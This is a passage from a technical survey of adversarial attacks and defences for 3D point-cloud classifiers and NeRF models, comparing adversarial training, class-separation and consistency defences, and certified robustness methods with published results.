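Sun and colleagues, who broke DUP-Net, found that adversarial training works poorly with PointNet's max pooling. During training, the gradient for each feature reaches only one of about 1,024 points, the one with the maximum value. In the three-point example from the first section, the gradient for feature 1 would train the network on point A but not on B or C.

They tried other pooling steps in PointNet and trained each version on ModelNet40 against seven-step PGD with an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.05, about 11 centimetres on a 4.5-metre car. The test used 200 steps at the same budget:

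| Pooling | Accuracy, unaltered | Accuracy, attacked |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 84.6% | 7.5% |
| Max | 80.5% | 16.1% |
| Sum | 76.3% | 25.1% |
| Attention (best of three on attacked clouds) | 73.9% | 25.4% |
| FSPool (sorting) | 82.8% | 29.8% |
| SoftPool (sorting) | 79.8% | 30.1% |
| DeepSym (sorting) | 82.7% | 33.6% |

A few extreme values hardly change the median, which should help, but median pooling also slows the attack down. Seven steps in training therefore produce only weak adversarial examples, while 200 steps at test time find much stronger ones. Sum pooling sends a gradient to every point but gives all points the same weight, which lowers accuracy on unaltered objects. Attention pooling learns a weight for each point but applies it to all of that point's features, and it did little better than sum pooling.

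The sorting methods list each feature's values from largest to smallest. Feature 1 in the example gives 0.9, 0.5, 0.2. FSPool multiplies the list by learned weights and adds up the products. Weights of 1, 0, 0 would reproduce max pooling, while weights of 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 give 0.64 and send a gradient to all three points. DeepSym, by Sun and colleagues, replaces the weighted sum with a five-layer network that takes the sorted list as input and outputs one number. It also transforms the features before sorting, because the preceding layer sets about half of them to zero and tied values have no stable order.

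When trained with 20 attack steps instead of seven, PointNet with DeepSym kept 47.0% accuracy under the same 200-step attack, 28.5 percentage points more than with max pooling and 6.5 more than with SoftPool. DeepSym helped less on two other networks that pool over all points. With seven-step training, it raised robust accuracy from 21.8% to 26.9% on DeepSets and from 21.5% to 31.4% on DSS.

Max pooling may be more robust than its 18.5% accuracy suggests. In their paper on the PointDP purifier, Sun, Nie and colleagues report that an adversarially trained PointNet, which they describe as having a single max-pooling layer, kept 52.1% accuracy under PGD with the same budget and 40.5% under AutoAttack, which tunes its own step size. The training recipe therefore seems to matter as much as the pooling. The pooling study supports this, since leaving random rotations out of the training improved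 its baselines, although DeepSym still led by 13.6 points.

### When the gradients mislead the attacker

A white-box test that relies on gradients can overstate a classifier's robustness if those gradients are misleading. One check is to run black-box attacks as well. If they succeed more often than the white-box attacks despite using less information, this suggests gradient obfuscation.

DeepSym passed this check. PointNet with DeepSym kept 72% to 73% accuracy against three black-box attacks with 2,000 queries per object, compared with 52.5% and 55.4% against two iterative white-box attacks. Sun, Nie and colleagues ran the same check on standard adversarial training, again with an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.05, and got a very different result for two of their three networks:

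| Attack | Access | PointNet | DGCNN | PCT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 87.8% | 90.6% | 89.7% |
| PGD | White-box | 52.1% | 67.4% | 51.3% |
| AutoAttack | White-box | 40.5% | 56.4% | 47.2% |
| SPSA | Black-box | 56.7% | 7.8% | 11.4% |
| Nattack | Black-box | 55.1% | 5.4% | 6.5% |

They summarise this as a fall in robust accuracy to about 10%, but that figure applies only to DGCNN and the transformer PCT. PointNet was more robust to the black-box attacks than to AutoAttack, as expected.

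They blame the layers that find each point's nearest neighbours. Such a layer ranks the other points by distance, keeps the closest $k$ and looks up their features. The gradient passes through the features but not through the choice of neighbours. If the farthest of a point's $k$ neighbours is 0.100 away and the next candidate is 0.101 away, a shift of 0.002 can swap them and make the output jump, but the gradient doesn't reflect this. SPSA and Nattack compare the outputs for randomly altered copies of the cloud, so they can detect such jumps. DGCNN and PCT use these layers heavily, and PointNet doesn't use them at all.

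The explanation fits the table, but the three networks differ in other ways, and the paper doesn't test DGCNN with its neighbours held fixed. The neighbour layers also don't stop gradient attacks by themselves, since many of the attacks in earlier sections fooled an ordinary DGCNN nearly every time. Adversarial training may lead the network to rely on the jumps because that easily defeats the attack used in training.

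Later evidence is mixed. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2023) repeat the criticism of adversarial training in *A Critical Revisit of Adversarial Robustness in 3D Point Cloud Recognition*, but their paper is a later version of the PointDP paper, so it is not an independent check. Gu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Robust Prompt Distillation for 3D Point Cloud Models*, found a faint sign of the same problem on ModelNet40. Their adversarially trained model averaged 65.9% accuracy under white-box attacks and 62.4% under attacks transferred from another model.

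*Beyond Defenses* (Alonso, Li and Li, 2026) found no such sign. Its adversarially trained DGCNN kept 50.9% accuracy against a transfer attack and 42.6% against white-box PGD. The paper also applied adversarial training to PointNet++ and CurveNet, although Sun, Nie and colleagues had said that random sampling inside these networks makes it unworkable. But the attack used for training in *Beyond Defenses* had an $\ell_2$ limit of 0.05. If that limit covers the whole cloud, it is a sixth of the average distance Xiang and colleagues needed to fool PointNet, so the attack was probably too weak to cause the problem. Transfer attacks are also a weaker check than SPSA and Nattack, which query the defended network itself.

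### Training against one kind of attack

Adversarial training protects only against changes in the set $S$. If $S$ contains only small shifts of points, training never includes a cloud with a fifth of its points missing or with new points added beside it, so the objective doesn't penalise mistakes on such clouds.

Training on shifted points can make other attacks more effective. In tests in *3D-ANC* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026), adversarial training raised PointNet's accuracy under an iterative gradient attack from 1.6% to 15.1%, but lowered it from 48.7% to 22.0% when the attacker added points and from 65.0% to 36.3% when the attacker deleted them. The gentler training by Alonso and colleagues avoided this side effect and slightly improved PointNet's results against both adding and deleting points. *Improving Adversarial Robustness for 3D Point Cloud Recognition at Test-Time* (2024)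 cites adversarial training's poor transfer to unseen attacks as a reason to prefer purifiers.

*Benchmarking and Analyzing Robust Point Cloud Recognition* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2023) broadens the training set through hybrid training, which divides the objects of each class into equal groups and attacks each group differently. One attack adds 200 points to each object, another removes the 300 points with the highest saliency, and a third uses PGD with an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.20.

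They tested this and other defences with 11 untargeted attacks on eight networks. The attacker computes every altered cloud on a separately trained PointNet and doesn't know the defence. Attacks that shift points have an $\ell_\infty$ limit of 0.16, and the others add 100 points or delete 200. The best defence combined hybrid training with outlier removal and the surface-reconstruction network from IF-Defense. With PointNet as the victim, the accuracies were:

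| Attack | No defence | Hybrid training | Combined defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 34.3% | 80.2% | 76.7% |
| Points deleted | 59.6% | 77.6% | 80.8% |
| Points added | 71.8% | 83.4% | 87.3% |
| Shape-invariant | 31.4% | 53.1% | 76.3% |
| L3A | 45.4% | 50.3% | 75.0% |
| Tsai and colleagues | 45.1% | 64.7% | 85.5% |

Hybrid training worked well against the three kinds of attack it trained on. It helped much less against the last three attacks, and hardly at all against L3A, even though they also shift points. So training on one point-shifting attack does not protect a classifier as well against others. The cleaning steps closed most of this gap.

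Over all networks and attacks, accuracy averaged 83.45% with the combined defence, 75.19% with outlier removal alone, and 67.06% with no defence. The undefended average shows that the test was mild. The attack by Xiang and colleagues, for example, left an undefended PointNet at 85.6%, two points below its accuracy on unaltered clouds. Ji and colleagues argue that real attackers rarely have access to the model, which is a fair reason to measure transfer attacks. But the 83.45% doesn't measure accuracy against an attacker who knows about the defence.

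Some of the benchmark's figures for hybrid training also look wrong. PointNet's result against the shape-invariant attack is 76.26% in one table but 53.08% in the full results. The higher figure is identical to the combined defence's result. For four of the eight networks, the hybrid-training results against two attacks match those of IF-Defense to two decimal places. The 79.35% average for hybrid training is therefore unreliable, but the full results for the other four networks, including PointNet, do not duplicate those of IF-Defense.

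### Spreading the classes apart

Three defences from 2026 try to avoid choosing attacks for training. 3D-ANC, the method of Huang, Li and colleagues, is based on the idea that networks are easy to fool because their features for different classes overlap. An ordinary classifier learns a weight vector for each class and picks the class whose vector best matches the object's features. 3D-ANC fixes these vectors so that all pairs are equally far apart. For $K$ classes and vectors $m_i$ of length 1,

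$$m_i \cdot m_j = -\frac{1}{K-1} \quad (i \neq j)$$

The vectors are 120° apart with three classes, but only 91.5° apart with the 40 classes of ModelNet40, which is barely more than a right angle. The benefit must therefore come from training, which pulls each object's features onto its class's vector.

The method also lets the whole set of vectors rotate during training, which keeps the angles between them but helps with uneven class sizes (ModelNet40 has about 900 chairs and fewer than a tenth as many bowls). An extra loss pulls each object towards the average features of its own class and pushes it away from the nearest other class, which is meant to separate lookalikes such as desks and tables. On PointNet, the full method raised average robust accuracy by 39.3 points, and the fixed vectors alone raised it by 38.1. The other parts mainly recovered accuracy on unaltered objects.

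The defence raised average accuracy against five attacks on ModelNet40 from 39.5% to 78.8% on PointNet, from 27.2% to 80.9% on DGCNN and from 47.5% to 77.3% on PCT. The best other defence on DGCNN, a diffusion purifier, reached 46.9%.

These are large gains for a change to the last layer and the loss, and there is reason to doubt them. If features line up with their class's vector, an attacker has to rotate them by about 46° to change the predicted class. But the method doesn't directly limit how far a small movement of the points can rotate the features, and robustness depends on that as much as on the gap between classes.

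The iterative gradient attack was stronger than the shape-invariant attack on an undefended PointNet, leaving 1.6% accuracy rather than 18.7%, but weaker with 3D-ANC, leaving 80.2% rather than 53.0%. This reversal is also suspicious. The gradient attack may have stalled on the defended network without exploiting all its weaknesses.

Huang, Li and colleagues support their idea with a correlation of 0.96 between how well a model separates the classes and how robust it is. Four of the nine models compared are versions of 3D-ANC, which score high on both measures, so the correlation would look much the same if something else about 3D-ANC caused its results.

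### Consistent answers under small changes

MAPR (Manifold-Aligned Point Recognition), the method of Alonso and colleagues, trains the network to give similar answers for similar shapes. It first adds descriptions $\Phi(X)$ of the local geometry to each point's coordinates. They include a curvature estimate, which is the point's distance from the average position of its neighbours, and smoothed coordinates averaged over larger and larger neighbourhoods. Training then compares each cloud $X$ with a copy $X'$ that has been slightly rotated and jittered, and adds the penalty

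$$\frac{D(p, q)}{\lVert \Phi(X) - \Phi(X') \rVert^2 + \epsilon}$$

where $D$ measures how much the predicted class probabilities $p$ and $q$ differ, and $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. A given disagreement costs more if the measured geometry has hardly changed.

The theory concerns changes that preserve the object's geometry, but the method does not strictly follow it in practice. Random jitter moves points off the surface as well as along it. Smoothed coordinates rotate with the object, so a pure rotation increases the denominator and weakens the penalty even though the shape is unchanged. One listed descriptor, meant to record point density, multiplies a vector of ones by a matrix whose rows each sum to 1. The result is always 1, so the descriptor as written carries no information.

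Alonso and colleagues tested MAPR with eight attacks on five networks. Average robust accuracy rose by 20.02 percentage points on ModelNet40 and by 8.83 on the real scans of ScanObjectNN. On ModelNet40, the gain ranged from 7.9 points for CurveNet to 29.7 for PointMLP. The added descriptions alone raised PointNet's robust accuracy only from 37.9% to 39.1%. The penalty alone raised it to 42.5%, and both together raised it to 53.1%.

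The averages include easy tests, such as deleting 100 of 2,048 points, which left even an undefended PointNet with 87.9% accuracy. On ScanObjectNN, $\ell_\infty$ PGD still reduced the accuracy of three of the five MAPR networks to between 6% and 7.2%, and that of the best one to 26.3%.

MAPR also puts a nearest-neighbour graph in front of every network, even PointNet, which had none. That is the component Sun, Nie and colleagues blame for obfuscated gradients, so a comparison with attacks that don't use MAPR's gradients is informative. One of the eight attacks averages the gradients of several substitute models and transfers the result. On ModelNet40, the accuracies for two networks were:

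| Network and training | White-box PGD ($\ell_\infty$) | Transferred PGD |
|---|---|---|
| DGCNN, ordinary | 7.5% | 39.2% |
| DGCNN, adversarial | 42.6% | 50.9% |
| DGCNN, MAPR | 50.2% | 47.2% |
| PointMLP, ordinary | 10.8% | 21.6% |
| PointMLP, adversarial | 32.8% | 37.0% |
| PointMLP, MAPR | 55.8% | 50.9% |

With ordinary or adversarial training, the white-box attack did more damage than the transferred attack on both DGCNN and PointMLP. With MAPR, the transferred attack did more damage on both, and also on the other three MAPR networks. The reversal is small, but it suggests that part of MAPR's gain under white-box PGD comes from gradients that are less useful to the attacker. Under the transferred attack, which gives a more cautious estimate, MAPR was slightly worse than adversarial training on DGCNN and clearly better on PointMLP.

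MAPR trains about twice as fast as PGD-based adversarial training. Its overall lead over adversarial training is less certain, because the adversarially trained model in the comparison had trained against very small changes.

### Borrowing from a vision-language model

Gu and colleagues defend a classifier that matches point clouds to text. It builds on vision-language models, which learn from captioned pictures to give an image and its description similar feature vectors. Some 3D networks learn to produce vectors in the same space, so they can classify a point cloud by comparing its vector with those of phrases that contain the class names. The defence, MRPD (Multimodal Robust Prompt Distillation), leaves the pretrained network unchanged and learns only a few extra input vectors, called prompts. The best version has ten for the point cloud and three for the text.

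Three teacher models guide the student's training. An image encoder processes depth images rendered from the cloud, a text encoder processes the class phrases, and a stronger 3D network processes the unaltered cloud. Training pulls the student's features towards each teacher's, but only for objects where the correct class is among that teacher's top few predictions. This filter is meant to stop the student from copying the teacher's mistakes. The teachers' weights are also learned, and ended at about 55 for the 3D network, 47 for the image encoder and 1.2 for the text encoder. After training, the defender discards the teachers and keeps the prompts.

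The defence uses images in training because a change made to fool a 3D network often has little effect once the cloud is turned into a flat image. That may make the image encoder a stable teacher, but the finished classifier doesn't use images, so an attacker only has to fool the point-cloud network.

On ModelNet40, MRPD averaged 72.6% accuracy against eight white-box attacks, compared with 65.9% for adversarial training and 59.5% for IF-Defense. The comparison with IF-Defense is unfair because it and the other purifiers protect a model without learned prompts, which classifies only 71.0% of unaltered objects correctly, compared with 90.5% for MRPD. The attacks lowered IF-Defense's accuracy by only 3.5 points on average, so most of the gap between it and MRPD comes from the weaker model. Adversarial training is a better comparison because it reaches 90.0% on unaltered objects. On ScanObjectNN,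 MRPD was more accurate than adversarial training under attack (67.4% compared with 64.2%) but almost five points less accurate on unaltered scans.

On ModelNet40, MRPD's average accuracy was again lower under transferred attacks (65.7%) than under white-box ones (72.6%), and six of the eight attacks did more damage when transferred. Under AOF, the low-frequency attack, accuracy was 54.9% for the white-box version and 36.2% for the transferred one. Transferred attacks are normally weaker, as they were by a wide margin on the undefended model, so the white-box attacks on MRPD were probably far from the strongest possible. On ScanObjectNN, MRPD's two averages were almost equal.

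### How hard the three defences were tested

The main papers on the three defences report these tests:

| Defence | Attacks that shift points | Adding | Deleting | Transferred attacks | Adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3D-ANC | 7 | 1 | 1 | None | None |
| MAPR | 6 | 1 | 1 | 1 | None |
| MRPD | 5 | 2 | 1 | All 8 | None |

The averages aren't comparable, because the same undefended DGCNN design scores 27.2% in 3D-ANC's tests and 45.6% in MAPR's. Only 3D-ANC was tested against HiT-ADV, an attack that deforms whole regions smoothly, and it kept 66.1% accuracy on PointNet. None of the three papers includes DeepSym in its comparisons.

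The lack of adaptive attacks is a slightly smaller problem here than with purifiers, because these defences are part of the classifier and an ordinary white-box attack on the finished network already passes through them. An attacker who knew the design could still do better. Against 3D-ANC, the attack could push an object's features directly towards another class's fixed vector. Against MAPR, it could account for changes in the neighbour graph or avoid using gradients. SPSA and Nattack need only the classifier's outputs and would work on all three defences, but none of the main papers reports a test with either.

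## Guarantees that hold against every attack within a limit

Testing a model against known attacks can't rule out a stronger one, as the history of DUP-Net shows. A certificate is a proof that no attack within a stated limit can change the model's prediction on a given input. Certified accuracy is the share of test objects that the model classifies correctly and for which the proof succeeds. It is a lower bound on the model's accuracy under the strongest attack within the limit, while accuracy under any particular attack within the limit is only an upper bound.

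A certificate guarantees that a prediction won't change under any attack within the limit, but the prediction may still be wrong. A network that calls every object a chair would be certified on every input. A failed proof doesn't mean that an attack exists, since the proofs tend to underestimate how much change a classifier can withstand. The guarantee is still useful when the classifier receives a cloud that someone may already have altered. If changing up to 30 points in that cloud can't change the classifier's answer, and the attacker changed at most 30, the classifier would have given the same answer for the original cloud.

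The limit can be on how many points change or on how far they move. A guarantee that limits the number of changed points holds wherever those points move, but it doesn't cover an attacker who shifts every point very slightly. A guarantee that limits distance covers small shifts of every point, but normally not added or deleted points.

### Taking a vote over random samples

*PointGuard* (Liu, Jia and Gong, 2021) assumes a limit on the number of points an attacker can change. It draws many small random samples from the cloud, classifies each one separately and returns the most common answer. If the attacker changes only a few points, most samples contain none of them.

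Take a cloud of $n = 1{,}024$ points, samples of $k = 16$ and $r = 10$ altered points. The share of samples without an altered point is

$$q = \binom{n-r}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k} = \frac{1014 \times 1013 \times \dots \times 999}{1024 \times 1023 \times \dots \times 1009} \approx 0.854$$

The attacker can therefore influence at most 14.6% of the votes. In the worst case, all of these votes move from the correct class to the runner-up, so the gap between the two shrinks by twice that amount. If the correct class has a share $p_1$ of the votes on the unaltered cloud and the runner-up has $p_2$, the answer can't change as long as

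$$p_1 - p_2 > 2(1 - q)$$

Suppose 75% of the samples are classified as a chair and 10% as a stool. With ten altered points, chair keeps at least 60.4% of the votes and stool gets at most 24.6%. Chair's minimum share stays above stool's maximum for up to 24 altered points. Even if every sample voted for chair, the guarantee would cover at most 43 altered points, because with 44, more than half of the samples contain at least one.

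Deleting or adding points does less damage than modifying them. Modifying a point removes samples that may have produced votes for chair and creates new ones that could produce votes for stool, whereas deletion only removes samples and addition only creates them. By the same reasoning, the chair in the example can withstand 64 deletions or 32 additions.

There are more than $10^{34}$ ways to choose 16 points from 1,024, so nobody can count all the votes. PointGuard draws 10,000 samples and calculates bounds on the vote shares that hold with a probability of at least 99.99%. The certificate therefore has at most a 0.01% chance of being wrong.

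On ModelNet40, with 2,048 points per cloud and PointNet as the classifier, certified accuracy was 69.7% against an attacker who could modify any 30 points. An existing attack with the same allowance reduced an ordinary PointNet to 0%. Against deletions, Liu, Jia and Gong compare their guarantee with the accuracy that DUP-Net's developers had measured under one attack:

| Points deleted | PointGuard, certified | DUP-Net, measured |
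|---|---|---|
| 50 | 73.4% | 76.1% |
| 100 | 64.3% | 67.7% |
| 150 | 53.5% | 57.7% |

PointGuard loses about three or four percentage points of accuracy but guarantees its predictions against every deletion attack within the size limit. The guarantee covers only the label. If an attacker stays within the limit but deletes enough of a lamp to make it look like something else, the classifier will still call it a lamp.

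Smaller samples are less likely to contain an altered point, but they are harder to classify, so accuracy on unaltered clouds falls. The classifier handles small samples much better when it is trained on them instead of on whole clouds.

### Splitting the cloud into fixed groups

*PointCert* (Zhang, Jia and colleagues, 2023) divides a point cloud into groups without randomness. It converts each point's coordinates to a string of text, applies the hash function MD5, which turns any text into a large, random-looking number, and divides the result by the number of groups $m$. The remainder determines the point's group, so the same point always goes to the same group, regardless of the other points in the cloud or their order. The classifier labels each group, and the most common label becomes the prediction for the whole cloud.

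Each point belongs to exactly one group, so adding or deleting a point affects one vote. Modifying a point can affect two, because the point leaves one group and its new coordinates usually place it in another. Let $M_1$ be the number of votes for the winning class and $M_2$ the number for the runner-up. Each affected group can take a vote from the winner and give it to the runner-up, which shrinks the gap by two. Leaving aside a small correction for ties, the answer is certain to stay the same for up to

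$$t = \left\lfloor \frac{M_1 - M_2}{2\tau} \right\rfloor$$

changed points, with $\tau = 1$ for additions or deletions and $\tau = 2$ for modifications. If 300 of 400 groups vote for chair and 40 for stool, the classifier can withstand 130 additions or 65 modifications. The attacker may know the hash function and choose coordinates that send points to particular groups, because the bound already assumes the worst choice.

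Fixing the random seed would also make PointGuard deterministic, but its guarantee would be weak. Its samples overlap, so in the worst case a single added point could appear in all of them.

Zhang, Jia and colleagues split clouds of 10,000 points into 400 groups of about 25 points each. Certified accuracy on ModelNet40 was 79% when the attacker could modify, add or delete any 50 points in any combination. The formula gives the same 79% for 100 additions or 100 deletions. Classifying a cloud took less than 0.51 seconds. PointCert processes each of the 10,000 points once, while PointGuard processes 160,000 points in 10,000 samples of 16.

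These results depend on a classifier trained on such small groups. A user who can't retrain the classifier can first run each group through a completion network, which fills in the missing parts of the shape. This worked better than giving the sparse groups directly to an ordinary classifier, but less well than retraining.

In the same test, Zhang, Jia and colleagues report that PointGuard's certified accuracy was zero at 50 changed points. This follows from the sample size, which they raised to 256 to match PointCert's accuracy on unaltered clouds. With samples that large, PointGuard cannot certify a cloud of 10,000 points against more than 26 modifications, even if the vote is unanimous. Smaller samples would have raised that limit but lowered accuracy on unaltered clouds. PointCert does seem to offer a better trade-off between accuracy and certified robustness, but its advantage is smaller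 than the score of zero makes it look.

PointGuard did better when an attack deleted thousands of points. PointCert's groups then become very small, while PointGuard's samples stay the same size.

### Adding noise to limit distance

Gaussian randomized smoothing, a method from image classification, also takes a vote, but over noisy copies of the whole cloud. The defender makes many copies, adds random noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every coordinate, and classifies each copy. If the attacker's shift is small compared with the noise, the noisy copies of the altered cloud look much like those of the original.

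The proof considers the worst classifier that would still give the observed votes. Suppose a share $p$ of the noisy copies, more than half, gets the correct label. For an attacker who shifts the cloud in one direction, the worst arrangement is a flat boundary at right angles to that direction, with every copy beyond it misclassified. The noise along any direction follows a bell curve, so this boundary lies at a distance of

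$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

from the original cloud, where $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ is the number of standard deviations below which a share $p$ of the bell curve lies. The correct class keeps its majority until the shift reaches the boundary, so $R$ is the certified $\ell_2$ distance. With $\sigma = 0.2$, it is 0.26 if 90% of the copies are right and 0.47 if 99% are.

The formula also shows why smoothing works poorly against attacks limited by the number of points they modify. A modified point can move up to 3.46, the diagonal of a cube with sides of length 2, so a certificate for one such point needs a radius of at least 3.46. In the comparison by Liu, Jia and Gong, $\sigma$ was 0.5. Even if 10,000 noisy copies all received the same label, the radius would be about 1.6, and reaching 3.46 would take trillions of copies. Smoothing therefore couldn't have certified any prediction against even one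 modified point in this comparison, which reports 0% certified accuracy for it at 30.

### A distance that ignores the order of the points

The ordinary $\ell_2$ distance compares the first point in one list with the first point in the other, and so on. If a cloud consists of the points (0, 0, 0) and (1, 0, 0), listing them in the opposite order gives a distance of $\sqrt{2}$, although the cloud is the same. Schuchardt, Scholten and Günnemann (2023), in *Provable Adversarial Robustness for Group Equivariant Tasks*, argue that a certificate should use the distance under the best possible pairing:

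$$\hat d(X, X') = \min_P \lVert X - P X' \rVert_2$$

Here $P$ runs over all the ways of reordering the points of $X'$. If the smoothed classifier ignores order, reordering the points doesn't help an attacker. When $\hat d(X, X')$ is within the certified radius, some reordering of $X'$ is within that radius of $X$ under the ordinary distance, so it gets the same label as $X$. Since the classifier ignores order, $X'$ gets that label too. The existing certificate therefore covers the larger set of clouds.

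For the argument to hold, the voting process must also give the same result regardless of the order of the points. PointNet and DGCNN have this property by design, and Gaussian noise preserves it because the noise is drawn the same way for every point. If the underlying classifier's output were also unchanged by rotating or shifting the whole object, the certificate would cover those changes too.

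On ModelNet40, more noise gave larger certified distances but lower accuracy. With $\sigma = 0.05$, the smoothed PointNet correctly classified 88% of unaltered clouds and DGCNN 90.4%. With $\sigma = 0.25$, accuracy fell to 75.5% and 79.9%. Schuchardt and colleagues certified distances up to 0.8 over this range of noise, and the maximum grew in proportion to $\sigma$, as the formula implies. DGCNN's certified accuracy was up to 6.3 percentage points higher than PointNet's at the highest noise level, but the two were almost equal at the lowest.

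The noise is much larger than the shifts it guards against. With $\sigma = 0.25$, the noise moves a typical point by about 0.43, while an attack with a total distance of 0.8, spread evenly over 1,024 points, moves each point by 0.025.

### Following bounds through the layers

Voting produces a new, slower classifier, whereas verification leaves the network unchanged and bounds how much its outputs can change. *Robustness Certification for Point Cloud Models* (Lorenz, Ruoss et al., 2021) did this for PointNet with a program called 3DCertify. The program encloses all the permitted clouds in a simple shape, computes a shape that contains every possible output of each layer in turn, and checks whether the correct class has the highest score everywhere in the final shape.

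If one coordinate lies between 0.49 and 0.51 and another between 0.29 and 0.31, then twice the first minus the second lies between 0.67 and 0.73. Such intervals are easy to compute, but they don't capture how values depend on each other. If $x$ lies between 0.49 and 0.51, so does $1 - x$, and adding the two intervals gives 0.98 to 1.02, although the sum is always 1. These errors grow over several layers, so 3DCertify bounds each value by linear functions of earlier values, which preserve some of these dependencies.

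Max pooling is the hard part because it compares all the points. Let $y$ be the larger of $x_1$, which lies between −1 and 0.25, and $x_2$, which lies between 0 and 1. An earlier method used the constant bound $y \leq 1$. 3DCertify finds

$$y \leq 0.25 + 0.75\,x_2$$

which gives 0.4 instead of 1 when $x_2$ is 0.2. The cost of finding such bounds grows exponentially with the number of inputs, so the program pools up to ten values at a time and then pools the results. In a test with small rotations of clouds with 256 points, the tighter bound raised the certified share from 51.1% to 66.7%.

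For an attacker who can move every coordinate by up to 0.01, the results depend mostly on how the network was trained. The certified share here counts only objects that the network classifies correctly without an attack:

| Pooling and training | Accuracy, 64 points | Certified share, 64 points | Accuracy, 256 points | Certified share, 256 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max, ordinary | 85.7% | 0.0% | 86.1% | 0.0% |
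| Max, adversarial | 84.4% | 22.2% | 85.6% | 3.2% |
| Max, provable | 77.6% | 91.4% | 79.1% | 84.7% |
| Average, adversarial | 80.1% | 47.7% | 80.7% | 43.7% |
| Average, provable | 72.7% | 85.3% | 72.6% | 76.7% |

Provable training calculates interval bounds and penalises the worst output they allow, so the network learns to be both robust and easy to verify. With 2,048 points, the network reached 77.4% accuracy, and 94.9% of its correct classifications were certified, for a certified accuracy of about 73%.

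The certified shares may understate how robust the adversarially trained networks are. Average pooling does better than max pooling in those rows, but the verifier represents an average exactly and can only approximate a maximum, so part of the difference may come from that approximation rather than from the networks.

Lorenz and colleagues say this limit corresponds to the Hausdorff distance, but it is narrower because the Hausdorff distance ignores where each point started.

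3DCertify can also certify classifications against rotations up to a set angle. With 64 points per cloud, it certified 95.7% of correctly classified objects for rotations of up to 60° in either direction about the vertical axis, and 58.7% for rotations of up to 5° about all three axes. The program checks rotations in slices of 2°, so the one-axis test needs 60 slices and the three-axis test needs 125. With three axes, the number of slices grows with the cube of the angle. *TPC* (2022) uses randomized smoothing to certify such transformations, which gives probabilistic guarantees.

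A verified network classifies at normal speed because the proof is a separate calculation, but that calculation can be slow. In one rotation test with only 64 points, verification took 56 seconds when the program pooled four values at a time and 119 seconds when it pooled 12, which certified no more objects. Verification also requires bounds for every kind of layer. Lorenz and colleagues had to leave out PointNet's alignment networks, while the voting methods work with any classifier. Where verification does apply, it can certify larger distances. Schuchardt and colleagues cite an average certified $\ell_2$ distance of 0.959 for 3DVerifier, another verifier built for PointNet, which exceeds the largest distance they certified by smoothing.

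### Certified limits and the size of real attacks

The table sets these guarantees beside attacks from earlier sections, all on an undefended PointNet:

| Change | Certified | Size of actual attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Points modified | 30 of 2,048 (PointGuard, 69.7%) or 50 of 10,000 (PointCert, 79%) | 34 to 36 of 1,024 |
| Points added | 100 to a cloud of 10,000 (PointCert, 79%) | 51 to 88 on average |
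| Points deleted | 150 of 2,048 (PointGuard, 53.5%) | 200 of 1,024 |
| Total $\ell_2$ distance | Up to 0.8 (smoothing) | 0.30 to 0.52 |
| Shift in each coordinate | 0.01 (3DCertify, about 73%) | Budgets of 0.05 to 0.18 |

PointGuard's guarantee against 30 altered points corresponds to about 15 in a cloud of 1,024, because the bound depends on the share of points altered. Sixteen random points from a chair look much the same whatever the cloud's size, so the votes hardly change. A guarantee of 15 points rules out the two-point and five-point attacks by Tang and colleagues, but not their 34-point attack. An attacker might need to alter more points to fool PointGuard than to fool an undefended PointNet, but the certificate doesn't guarantee this.

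Smoothing appears to cover the usual attack distances, but only with heavy noise. The attack by Xiang and colleagues had an average distance of 0.30, and certifying that distance at $\sigma = 0.25$ requires the classifier to label 88.5% of the noisy copies correctly. At $\sigma = 0.05$, which barely reduces accuracy, the largest possible radius is only about 0.16. The 0.01 limit per coordinate also does not cover that attack, which moved some points by up to 0.03.

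Certificates against changed points also cover far fewer changes than an attacker can make by targeting a LiDAR sensor. The strongest laser attacks control thousands of points, while PointCert with 400 groups can certify at most 200 additions or 100 modifications.

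## Attacks on models that reconstruct a scene in a single pass

Fu and colleagues point out that the source views given to a single-pass model often come from the internet or other third parties, so an attacker may be able to alter them. The attacker can change the rendered image only indirectly, by altering these photographs.

### From a rendered view back to the photographs

NeRFool, the attack by Fu and colleagues, damages the view from one chosen camera, the target view. It starts by adding a small random change $\delta_i$ to each source view $I_i$. The model then renders the target view from the altered photographs, and the attack compares the result with the model's own rendering from the unaltered ones. The gradient of the difference shows how to adjust each $\delta_i$ to make the two renderings differ more. After each adjustment, the attack clips any pixel change that exceeds the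 budget $\epsilon$, and it repeats the process 500 times. The objective is

$$\max_{\lVert \delta_i \rVert_\infty \le \epsilon}\ \sum_{r \in R} \big\lVert \hat C(r;\, I + \delta) - \hat C(r;\, I) \big\rVert^2$$

where $R$ contains rays through the target view and $\hat C(r; I)$ is the colour that the model renders for ray $r$ from the photographs $I$. Because the attack compares the model with itself, the attacker doesn't need a real photograph taken from the target position.

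The attack was tested mainly on IBRNet, a generalizable NeRF. On LLFF, a set of eight real scenes photographed from the front, changing pixel values by at most 8 levels out of 255 cut IBRNet's PSNR from 23.73 to 13.30 dB with four source views. The typical error in a rendered pixel value therefore grew from about 17 levels to 55, several times the largest change made to any pixel in the source photographs. Doubling the limit to 16 levels lowered the PSNR only a little further, to 11.99 dB.

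More photographs improve an ordinary reconstruction, but they also give the attacker more pixels to alter. The table shows the effect on LLFF with a budget of 8. SSIM (structural similarity) compares local patterns in two images and equals 1 if they are identical.

| Source views | PSNR, clean | PSNR, attacked | Fall | SSIM, clean | SSIM, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 23.73 | 13.30 | 10.43 | 0.77 | 0.53 |
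| 6 | 24.52 | 13.00 | 11.52 | 0.80 | 0.57 |
| 10 | 25.13 | 12.86 | 12.27 | 0.82 | 0.60 |

Fu and colleagues conclude that using more source views makes the model more vulnerable. The attack does lower PSNR by a larger amount when there are more views, but mostly because the clean score is higher. Between four and ten views, the attacked PSNR drops by only 0.44 dB, and the attacked SSIM improves slightly. On a set of synthetic objects, the attacked PSNR was higher with six views than with four, and lowest with ten. The safest conclusion is that extra views don't protect the model if the attacker can alter all of them.

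The ranking of models also depends on the measure. With the same budget and four views, PSNR fell to 14.28 dB for GNT, which uses transformers, and to 16.57 dB for MVSNeRF. Fu and colleagues call MVSNeRF the most robust of the three models, but its SSIM fell to 0.36, the lowest score.
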